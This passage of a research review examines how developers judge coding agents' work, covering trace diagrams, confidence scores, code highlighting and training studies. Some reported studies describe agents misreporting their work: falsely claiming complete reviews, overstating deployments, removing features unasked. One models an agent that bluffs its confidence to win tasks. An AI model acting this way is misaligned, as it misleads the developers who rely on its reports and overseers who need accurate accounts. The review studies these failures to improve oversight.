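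The experiment also tested the effect of comments. Some assertions had none, and others had a comment that described the assertion exactly, left out one of its conditions, added a condition or did both. Comments didn't improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. Participants were right less often with incomplete comments than with exact ones (*p* = 0.037). They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with no comment, at 4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5 (*p* = 0.005).

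The safer conclusion from these two results is that an incomplete comment makes people more confident without making them more accurate. The results use different comparisons, so they don't quite show that an incomplete comment is worse than none. Accuracy was 54% with incomplete comments and 63% with none, but Kaufman and colleagues present this difference only as anecdotal.

Exact comments didn't help either. An exact comment only restates the assertion in English, which can help a reader understand what the assertion checks. To judge whether the function ought to pass that check, the reader has to compare the assertion with the description of the function.

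In a follow-up study that supports this explanation, ten programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They did better when they could match each part of an assertion with a part of the description. Several saw, for instance, that an assertion left out the requirement that all the numbers be integers. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong 7 out of 12 times. They may have turned to intuition when an assertion was hard, though, so intuition may not have caused the mistakes.

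More experienced programmers were no more accurate than less experienced ones in the main experiment. The functions were short exercises, though, and reviewing a patch in a familiar codebase might reveal differences in skill that these exercises didn't.

### Diagrams of what the agent did

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, found a much clearer benefit from VibeTrace, a tool that turns a coding agent's trace into a diagram. Each action is a node, lines join the actions in order, and failed actions are red. Clicking a node opens the full record of that action. The researchers based the diagram on recorded actions because users of coding agents, in interviews before the tool was built, had questioned whether they could trust agents' summaries of their own work.

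Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered multiple-choice questions about ten excerpts from real sessions. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Each participant saw five excerpts as diagrams and five as the ordinary text log of OpenCode, the agent on which VibeTrace runs. They answered 95% of questions correctly with the diagrams and 76% with the logs. They took 44 seconds per question with the diagrams and 100 with the logs.

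Both differences are too large to attribute to chance, but participants weren't asked whether the agent's work was correct or how confident they were. It is also easier to say where an error occurred when the diagram shows the failed action in red, and many errors don't produce a failed action. In Zhao and colleagues' example of an agent that built a website in the wrong folder, the command responsible failed without an error message, so a diagram like this might have had nothing to highlight.

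Failed actions can also be harmless. Yan and colleagues describe a user of VibeTrace who found three failed actions in a long research task. One was a search that had hit a usage limit, which didn't matter because later searches worked. The other two explained why the agent hadn't produced the web page he had asked for. VibeTrace's diagram helped him find all three quickly, but he had to read the details to learn which ones mattered.

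In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed users a diagram of the code instead of the agent's actions. Their tool, also called Rasoi, maps the codebase after each edit by the agent and highlights what the agent added, changed or removed. Twelve people used it for a week on their own projects.

Several users caught problems this way. One had asked an agent to make an Android app more robust and saw on the map that something was missing. The agent had removed a warning sound without being asked. Another had asked an agent to split a large program into modules. The map showed no new modules, so he suspected a problem before he ran the code, which turned out to be broken.

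At the end of the week, 10 of the 12 participants agreed that Rasoi had made them more confident in their own understanding of the code, while only two agreed that it had increased their trust in the agent. Sahni and colleagues see this as the right outcome for a review tool. That would be true if participants' understanding improved as much as their confidence, but the study didn't measure how accurate their judgements were, had no comparison group and didn't look for problems they had missed. The map also leaves out smaller parts of the code for readability, so it wouldn't show a function that raises the wrong type of error.

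A developer who feels she understands the code better may also check it less carefully.

### How much to infer from a final report

The final report is much shorter than the trace, and it may be the only account of the run that a developer reads. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports they sampled from real sessions. To judge a run from its report, a developer also needs to know how much a reassuring one should raise her estimate that the work is complete.

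Smyth and colleagues' results provide a rough answer for one kind of task, file review. Agents opened every file in 32% of the 1,140 runs, admitted leaving some unopened in 13%, and in the other 55% either wrongly claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files.

If every complete review produced a report that mentioned no unopened files, then 988 runs produced such a report, and the agent had opened every file in 366 of them (37%). A user who reads such a report should therefore raise her estimate of the probability that the review was complete only from 32% to 37%. An admission that some files went unread is much more informative, because it shows that the review was incomplete. Agents seldom made one, even though they were instructed to report how they had scoped their reviews.

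These reports could mislead users about the review's quality as well as its extent. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

The meaning of a report also depends on which agent wrote it. When Claude Opus 5 hadn't opened every file, it said so in 41% of runs and falsely claimed a complete review in the other 59%. Grok-4.6 made this false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but in 66% it didn't mention the gap. A user who has learned to rely on explicit statements from one agent could therefore be misled by another. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents, the reviews covered more files, but most of those that remained incomplete still had misleading reports.

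In real coding sessions, an agent's report can be wrong even when the evidence in it is genuine. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted or corrected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version of the code. Another reported that a plugin should start normally because it had passed a test with a simulated version of the program it was meant to run in. With the real program, the plugin froze. A developer who confirmed that these tests had been run might have trusted the reports more.

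Users could challenge only the claims they noticed, so the 339 probably underrepresent mistakes that are hard to see. In the random sample of 435 reports, which doesn't have this problem, 14% contained one false or unsupported claim and 23% contained two or more. The researchers' later tests of an automatic detector imply that about one in five individual claims was false or unsupported.

That doesn't mean a fifth of the work was bad. One agent added new items to a to-do list correctly but reported that the list had 14 items when it had ten. An agent can also describe unfinished work accurately. A developer therefore has to decide whether a claim matters to her before she spends time checking it.

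When users challenged a claim, resolving it took a median of three more user messages and under six minutes of the agent's time. Some claims took far longer, and the average was nearly 13 minutes. These times exclude users' reading and thinking.

Most of the false claims can be found by comparing the report with the records of the run. FaithDetector, a detector built on GPT-6 Astra, makes this comparison with guidance on common kinds of false claim. It flagged 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its warnings were right. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60%, and 79% of its warnings were right. Yang and colleagues tested the detector against their own annotations, not with developers, so it is unknown whether people who see its warnings make better decisions about what to accept.

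### Why some cues helped

These results differ partly because the researchers asked users to do different things. VibeTrace's users had to work out what had happened in a trace, which contained the answers. Magentic-UI's users had to decide whether an answer was correct, which could depend on a web page the agent had never opened. A diagram that makes a trace easier to read would help with the first task but might do little for the second.

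Where people did judge correctness, the clearest gain came from the planner explanations. These contained the right answer, so participants who trusted them became more accurate. The checklist in the final Magentic-UI study contained the agent's own account of what it had achieved, so participants who trusted it accepted the agent's mistakes. Trusting a clear statement can therefore help or harm, depending on whether somebody has checked it.

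Accuracy alone doesn't make a cue useful. Exact comments on assertions described them correctly but didn't compare them with what the function was supposed to do, and the comments didn't help. Rasoi's users made this kind of comparison themselves, and they caught problems when the map didn't match their expectations about which parts of the code should change. Cues may be particularly useful when they reveal what is missing, such as a file the agent never opened or a module it never created, because people reading a plausible account of what an agent did have little reason to think about what it didn't do.

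Researchers could test this explanation by giving finished patches to three groups of developers. One group would also get a checklist ticked according to the agent's report. A second would get a checklist ticked by a program that compares the request with the code and the records of the run. The third would get no checklist. All the developers would state the probability that each patch was correct. The patches should include some with false reports and some with accurate reports of incorrect work.

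If only the independently checked ticks improved discrimination, the source of the information would matter more than its layout. If both checklists raised confidence equally, developers could not tell a checked claim from an unchecked one, and the interface would have to make the difference obvious. The patches with accurate reports would show whether checking an agent's claims is enough, or whether developers then treat an accurate report as proof of good work.

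## Experiments on confidence scores and uncertainty highlighting

A tool can give a developer an estimate of how likely an agent's code is to be correct, instead of helping her check it herself. It might show a percentage beside the patch, shade doubtful lines yellow or have the model write "I'm not sure". Researchers have tried such displays with quiz questions and short pieces of code, which are much simpler than a coding agent's run.

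### Where confidence scores come from

A language model writes code one token at a time, and it gives a probability to every token it could write next. The probability of the token it chose can serve as a measure of its confidence at that point. To score a whole suggestion of *k* tokens, a tool can take the geometric mean of their probabilities:

confidence = (P(*t*₁) × P(*t*₂) × … × P(*t*ₖ))^(1/*k*)

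Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 give a confidence score of 0.69, their geometric mean. The score takes little extra compute because the model already calculates the probabilities. But a low probability doesn't always mean the code is wrong. When a model names a new variable, many names would work, so each one has a low probability.

A tool can also prompt the model to state its confidence, or to judge whether its answer is true, and then use the probability of the word "true". It can also run the model several times and measure how often the results agree. With a coding agent, this requires several full runs and a comparison of what the patches do, because two correct patches can look quite different. Finally, a second model trained on records of programmers' edits can predict which parts of a suggestion people are likely to change.

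### People's confidence and the model's own

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much useful information in a model's own confidence fails to reach its users. They used GPT-3.5 (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) for multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini (2024) for trivia. Each of 122 people read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities.

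In the table, a lower calibration error and a higher AUC are better. The last column shows people's results when the wording of the answer matched the model's confidence.

| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
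| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own confidence was a much better guide. People also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly due to the choice of questions, which deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the chosen trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of a larger sample. The choice of questions can't explain people's low AUCs, though, which measure how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

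In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the models' answers were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the models' real confidence. The answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words, and the data favoured no real difference.

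Steyvers and colleagues simulated matched wording by keeping only the judgements from the second experiment in which the wording suited the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. Matching closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in AUC. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which overstates the benefit, but the average AUC for GPT-3.5 across all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65. Another experiment with differently phrased explanations gave similar results.

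In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers. Matched wording helped them judge the models' answers but didn't make their own more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to correct a doubtful answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning about a patch could be more useful to a developer, who may well be able to find the fault, or less useful if she had already seen that the task was difficult.

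In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 people used three automated code reviewers that explained their recommendations in different amounts of detail. The amount of explanation affected people's trust and how often they agreed with the recommendations, and the paper suggests that more explanation may lead developers to question the AI more often. But how often people agreed doesn't show whether they questioned the recommendations that were wrong.

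### Highlighting doubtful code

A developer can't tell from a single score for a patch which parts to check. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of highlighting the parts of a suggestion most likely to need attention. Thirty employees of a large technology company each corrected three short, faulty Python programs written by Codex, a 2022 code-completion model, with ten minutes for each program. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given low probabilities, and one had them on the tokens programmers were likely to edit.

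To find the likely edits, the researchers first had nine other programmers correct the programs, with six working on each program. They highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed, then set the low-probability cut-off so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
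| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no measurable benefit. It often marked correct code, such as the words "class" and "return", and missed real errors. In one program, it missed Codex's use of "end", a keyword Python doesn't have. With likely edits highlighted instead, participants were significantly faster than with low-probability tokens highlighted, and they added less code than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

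Highlighting the tokens that programmers were likely to edit also led participants to change more of them. Participants kept 35% of these tokens with highlights and 54% without. Highlighting low-probability tokens hardly changed how often participants edited them, so a highlight alone isn't enough to make a programmer change code.

This was close to a best case, because the highlights were based on corrections people had already made to the same programs. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected. Even good highlights may lead people to assume the rest of the code is fine. One program added an unwanted zero to every result, and only that zero was highlighted. Deleting it made the program pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one case they didn't cover. Three of the nine people who saw the highlight submitted the program with that fault,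 about the same proportion as among those who didn't see it, but they did so faster. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overreliance, but the evidence is too thin to tell.

### Confidence scores in a code editor

Edits to real code could supply much more training data for such predictions. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 24.8 million code completions that developers had seen in their editors during the first half of 2025. The completions came from Mellum, a small JetBrains model, and developers accepted 26% of them. The researchers tested whether the model's average token probability could predict which completions developers would accept.

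The raw confidence scores were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.300. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and outcomes, reduced the calibration error to 0.09 and the Brier score to 0.195. But predicting the average acceptance rate every time would have given a Brier score of 0.192, so even the rescaled scores were no better than the average at predicting whether a developer would accept a completion.

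Fitting a separate curve for each developer, and updating it as the developer accepted or rejected completions, did slightly better. The average skill score was 0.02, barely better than always predicting the acceptance rate, and skill was highest for the most active users. When there was little data, fitting a separate curve for each developer on each project gave worse predictions than the acceptance rate did.

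Acceptance is also a poor substitute for correctness, since developers sometimes accept a faulty completion and repair it later. A tool trained on its users' decisions to predict acceptance could give high scores to code that looks correct but isn't, which is the code developers most need help spotting.

Koohestani and colleagues showed 153 professional developers mock-ups of two displays. About half preferred coloured highlighting on lines of generated code, 37% preferred a coloured signal beside each completion, and 11% wanted neither. Both displays had a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5. Earlier interviewees had preferred colours and explanations to numbers, as had the participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study. One of those participants said of a percentage for the whole program, "if it is not 100 percent correct, we still need to debug it". The developers in the survey saw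 only still images, so their preferences don't show whether either display would improve their decisions.

### Why a calibrated score can miss the failures

Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be similar for many right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses simulated data to show how many correct answers a model would have to withhold to reduce its errors. The example model gets 25% of its answers wrong and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of, it would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. That share would be about 28% with an AUC of 0.85, and would fall below 5% only with an AUC of at least 0.95. Published AUCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

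A developer who uses a score to decide which patches to check faces the same trade-off. Suppose that 25 of 100 patches are faulty, that the scores have an AUC of 0.71, and that the scores of good and faulty patches follow bell curves of the same width. To catch 20 of the 25 faulty patches, she would have to check about 59 of the 100 patches, 39 of them good. If she checked 59 patches at random, she would catch about 15 faulty ones.

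Yona and colleagues propose that models answer even when uncertain, with wording that reflects how likely they would be to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Users still get the correct answers and can decide what to check. The wording can't warn them about mistakes that the model would make every time.

Code models sometimes produce incorrect code with high confidence. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* compared 17 confidence signals for four small open models, including token probabilities, agreement between samples and another model's verdict. The best signal for each combination of model and benchmark had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70, and no signal was consistently the best. One faulty program compared only neighbouring items in a list instead of every pair, but had about the same confidence as a correct program for the same task.

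Choosing the programs with the highest confidence scores sometimes helped. On a benchmark of basic Python problems, CodeLlama's success rate was 46% overall and 66% among the tenth of its programs with the highest scores. But on a harder benchmark with 1,140 tasks, none of the programs in the top tenth worked, for either CodeLlama or a Qwen model. The same number of programs picked at random would have included about seven working ones for CodeLlama and nine for Qwen. A developer who had learned to trust high scores on simple tasks would have wrongly expected the top-scoring programs to work on the harder ones.

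Training can also raise a model's confidence without making that confidence more informative. OpenCoder, one of the models, had an average confidence of 0.92 in failing programs after it was trained to follow instructions, compared with 0.87 for the version without this training. How well its confidence separated failures from successes did not clearly change. A display's cut-offs may therefore need retesting after every model update, even if the new model writes better code.

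Unlike these models, a coding agent takes many steps, and the confidence in each step doesn't determine how likely the whole run is to be correct. Suppose that each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being correct. If errors occur independently, about 35% of runs will have no errors, but if they all occur in the same runs, 90% will have none. A display that showed 90% beside every step would be perfectly calibrated in both cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that errors at different steps were related, in runs of up to 50 steps by four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict outcomes better than the number of steps they had taken. Combining all the steps in one calibration score also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

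### When an agent gains from overstating confidence

A confidence score can also become less informative if the agent benefits from being used. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) modelled an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, the agent reports high or low confidence. The user sees the outcome only if she delegates the task, and she uses the outcomes she sees to judge the agent's ability and honesty.

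In this model, an agent that cares only about its fees has a reason to bluff. If the user assumed that every report was honest, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after a confident report, so bluffing would earn the agent a fee without hurting its reputation for honesty. The risk of losing later fees can make the agent bluff less often but can't make complete honesty its best strategy.

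The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and 56% of those it would probably fail. If the two kinds of task were equally common, a report of high confidence would raise the probability that a task was one of the easier ones only from 50% to 64%.

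On real maths questions, where the model had to estimate its own chance of success, the game raised the model's overconfidence from 10 to 19 percentage points. It also reduced the difference between the model's average confidence in right and wrong answers from 0.29 to 0.14. Of the answers in which the model had at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game and 74% in it.

A user who knows that the agent bluffs is only partly protected, because she can discount its confident reports but can't tell which ones are bluffs. Arghal and colleagues calculated that the model's reports would destroy 68% of the value a user could gain by delegating to an honest agent, and that even a user who knew exactly how often it bluffed could recover less than a third of that loss. They modeled the user as a mathematical rule, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond. It also doesn't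 show that commercial coding agents bluff to win work. Still, it is a reason to get confidence scores from a system that doesn't benefit when the user delegates a task or accepts a patch.

### What a display for coding agents would need

To improve a developer's predictions, a display has to give her information she doesn't already have. She can often see for herself that a task is difficult, and a score that reflects only that difficulty could make her more confident without making her more accurate. A useful test would compare predictions from developers alone, from the score alone, and from developers who can see the score. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people's judgements had lower AUCs than the models' own confidence, even with matched wording. Developers who know the codebase might do better than the score, or they might overrule it when it is right.

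The display also has to show which outcome its score predicts, because "85% confident" could refer to the code passing the tests or being fit to merge.

A user deciding whether to delegate a task needs the confidence score before the agent writes any code. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure* tested six such signals, computed only from the model's processing of the request. Most had AUCs close to chance, and the highest was 0.70. Running the agent several times would provide more evidence, but the user would then have paid for the work before deciding whether to request it.

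After the run, highlighting could direct the user to doubtful lines, but highlights on the patch alone can't show what the agent missed, such as the old names Ark left behind in its rename. To show those omissions, a display would need to cover the surrounding code too or list the places the agent never checked.

None of these experiments gave developers a confidence score for a coding agent's complete run and compared their predictions with the result. They also don't show how developers would use such a score after months of mostly successful runs. A developer who began checking only the highlighted lines could find more of the faults the tool predicts but fewer of the ones it misses.

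## Experiments on training and documentation

Developers could also learn about a coding agent's failures before they start using it, through practice, a workshop or written documentation. The closest evidence about a programming tool is on trust, not on how accurately users predict failures. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49.3% of students said they trusted GitHub Copilot more after a lecture on it, and 16.9% said they trusted it less. Some said they trusted it more because of its features or its use of the surrounding code. But users can know what a tool can do without knowing which of its suggestions will be wrong. Experiments that measured people's decisions had mixed results, and they used image classifiers, chat models and other systems much simpler than coding agents.

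### Lessons built from an AI's errors

Onboarding means teaching people about a system before they rely on it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to build the lessons automatically from a system's actual results:

1. People do the task both alone and with the AI. The researchers record who was right and when people used the AI's answer.
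2. A program turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together. It then searches for groups of cases in which a single rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would give better results than people's present habits.
3. A language model describes each group in words. The program looks for cases that don't fit the description, and the language model rewrites it.
4. Learners try a case from each group and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the rule, and how accurate people and the AI are on similar cases. Finally, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

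The search in step 2 looks for groups with the largest gain:

gain = Σ (error with people's present habits − error if they followed the rule)

The method therefore ignores mistakes that people already catch. If an agent often got renames wrong but every developer already checked them, a lesson about renames would have no gain.

Step 3 matters because first descriptions are often too broad. In one example, the group contained photographs of empty highways at night, but the first description didn't mention that the roads were empty. The program found a similar photograph outside the group that showed a city street full of cars. After two rewrites, the description specified an uncongested highway.

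Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition model. Each group had 50 people, who each judged 20 photographs. In the second, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer.

| | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
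|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, rule shown beside each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and rule | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI, lessons without descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |

The full lessons improved accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (*p* = 0.042), and no other condition was significantly better than having no lessons. The last row shows a rough test of practice alone, in which participants tried examples and learned whether they and the AI were right but never saw the descriptions. They scored 2.2 points below the people who had the full lessons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their examples also came from a different search method, so the trial can't show how much the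 descriptions added to practice.

On the exam questions, the lessons had no effect. Mozannar and colleagues think this is partly because GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants that they had little to gain from learning when to ignore it. Its explanations also sometimes included a statement that it couldn't answer, which warned participants even without the lessons. Showing the rule without any lessons seemed to make people slower and less accurate, although the drop in accuracy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

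### Which failures are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the exam lessons had failed. They first asked whether language models' errors form patterns that people could learn, and measured each possible pattern in two ways:

- Coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all errors
- Error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct answers that fit the pattern

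They treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least a third of the time. Teachable patterns did exist by this standard. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, five kinds of problem met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. In the exam set that Mozannar and colleagues had used, every mathematics subject met it, so the lesson there would be not to use GPT-3.5 for mathematics.

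A pattern can meet the threshold and still do little to help predict failures. Suppose an agent fails at 40 of 200 tasks, and 25 of the tasks are renames, of which it fails at 10. Renames then have a coverage of 25% and an error ratio of 0.67. A developer who had learned this pattern perfectly would give renames a 60% chance of success and all other tasks 83%. Her AUC would be only 0.58, because three quarters of the failures are in other tasks. She would need to remember several such patterns to predict failures well.

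In a test by Stringham and colleagues, the method that generated the automatic descriptions in the 2023 trials did not accurately recover error patterns they already knew about. Participants in the exam trial may therefore have learned rules that didn't describe GPT-3.5's errors very well. Giving a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common sometimes came close to recovering the known patterns.

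The 2023 trials also measured the accuracy of people's final answers, which can hide what they have learned. Someone may correctly expect the model to fail at a problem and still answer incorrectly because she can't solve it either. Stringham and colleagues therefore measured how well people predicted whether the model would succeed. In their user study, teaching improved people's predictions but not their accuracy when working with the model. This suggests that people can learn to predict a language model's errors from descriptions of its weaknesses, at least for short questions. Developers can use this skill even when they can't fix the code themselves, by asking a colleague to review it or by not giving the agent the task.

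### Showing how the AI did on similar cases

People may forget a lesson or fail to notice when it applies. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) instead showed information about an AI's strengths and weaknesses beside each case. They asked 272 people to judge whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation. Everyone made ten practice judgements and then 40 that counted, and learned after each one whether they were right.

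The AI was right 80% of the time. To find out where it was weak, the researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases into groups using a series of simple questions, to predict when the AI would be wrong. Participants in one condition saw the AI's accuracy for each case's group, such as 82.5%. The tree was only modestly informative, correctly predicting whether the AI had made a mistake 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

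| What participants saw besides the person's details | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people who had no AI. But the researchers recruited the group without AI separately rather than assigning people to it at random, so the group that saw only the AI's prediction is a fairer comparison. The gains over that group were smaller, at 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points. The ordinary confidence score, which needs no second model, did at least as well as the AI's record on similar people.

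The figures' effect depended on whether they were misleading. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight wrong predictions so that four had low figures and four had misleadingly high ones. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing the AI's accuracy on similar people cut the odds of following a wrong prediction by 45% when the figure was low and raised them by 88% when it was high. The confidence score had a similar effect in both cases.

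Participants apparently followed the numbers rather than learning where the AI was weak. Those who saw more information didn't report understanding the AI any better, and nobody later tested them without the numbers. For a coding agent, a note such as "succeeds at 60% of similar tasks" could improve a developer's predictions if similar tasks were grouped accurately. If a hard task were grouped with easy ones, the note would make her more confident in the agent on a task it is likely to fail.

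### Workshops, short texts and warnings

General lessons about AI take less work to prepare than lessons about a particular system, because nobody has to study that system's errors. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop covered how language models work and why fluent answers can be wrong. Pupils then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a satisfactory response, checking the response and improving the prompt.

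Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who hadn't each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When pupils who had attended accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt, which suggests they were better at telling good answers from poor ones.

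It is less clear that the pupils became better at recognising poor prompts, because they also accepted slightly fewer of the good ones, and their improvement in telling the two apart could be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made them more likely to act when they noticed a problem.

The study assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 who didn't finish. The pupils were 13 to 15 years old, and nobody tested them again after the two days. The benefit to their work was small. Those who attended scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, and the others scored 10.3.

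A much shorter intervention had a worse result. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it well. The longer text took about three and a half more minutes to read. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

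| | Brief introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |

Only the fall in the first row is statistically significant. The gap between the two rows, which measures how well students separated correct answers from wrong ones, shrank from 25 percentage points to 14. There were too few students to show that the longer text harmed their judgement, but the study found no improvement. Students who had read it nevertheless felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. A company that assessed its training by asking developers how much they had learned could therefore wrongly conclude that their judgement had improved.

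Encouraging people to be sceptical can also backfire. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a notice from a German research centre, describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. Telling people to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. However, Puppart and Aru cite several earlier experiments in which short texts or reminders reduced overreliance. They suggest that people may trust the simulated systems in such experiments differently from a real chatbot.

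The workshop may have worked better than the text because pupils spent two hours on it and practised checking answers. But the studies also differed in the participants' ages, the tasks and the measures, so they can't show which part of the workshop mattered.

### Practice with written explanations

Practice might teach people more if each example came with an explanation. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using language models as the learners. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to answer as readers with a limited background in statistics. These learners studied a small model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use.

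The readers studied five earlier forecasts and saw how wrong each had been. In one condition, they also saw a written explanation of each forecast. The readers then chose one of four ranges to estimate how wrong the next forecast would be, this time without an explanation.

Readers chose the right range 40.5% of the time after practice with explanations and 36.4% after practice without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did worse than they would have by always choosing the most common range (an error of 5% to 15%), which was right 45% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 seemed to benefit from the explanations, but GPT-4o did not.

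The readers' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. After practice with explanations, they were right 48% of the time when their confidence was 3 out of 5, but only 35% of the time when it was 4. The pattern was similar but weaker without explanations, and average confidence was the same in both conditions. The explanations therefore didn't correct the readers' confidence, but they probably didn't distort it either. Five examples may have been too few to learn from, and people might have responded differently.

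### Learning caution from a cautious AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested whether people can learn better calibration by watching an AI express uncertainty. In the study, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in photographs were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the truth after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw the predictions of an AI that was right 94% of the time. In the final test, they judged new cells without feedback or AI.

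All participants saw the same AI's predictions in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, which matched its accuracy and were usually close to 0% or 100%. A third group saw only its verdict, "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The reliability part of its Brier score, where lower is better, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. The reliability part hardly changed in the other groups.

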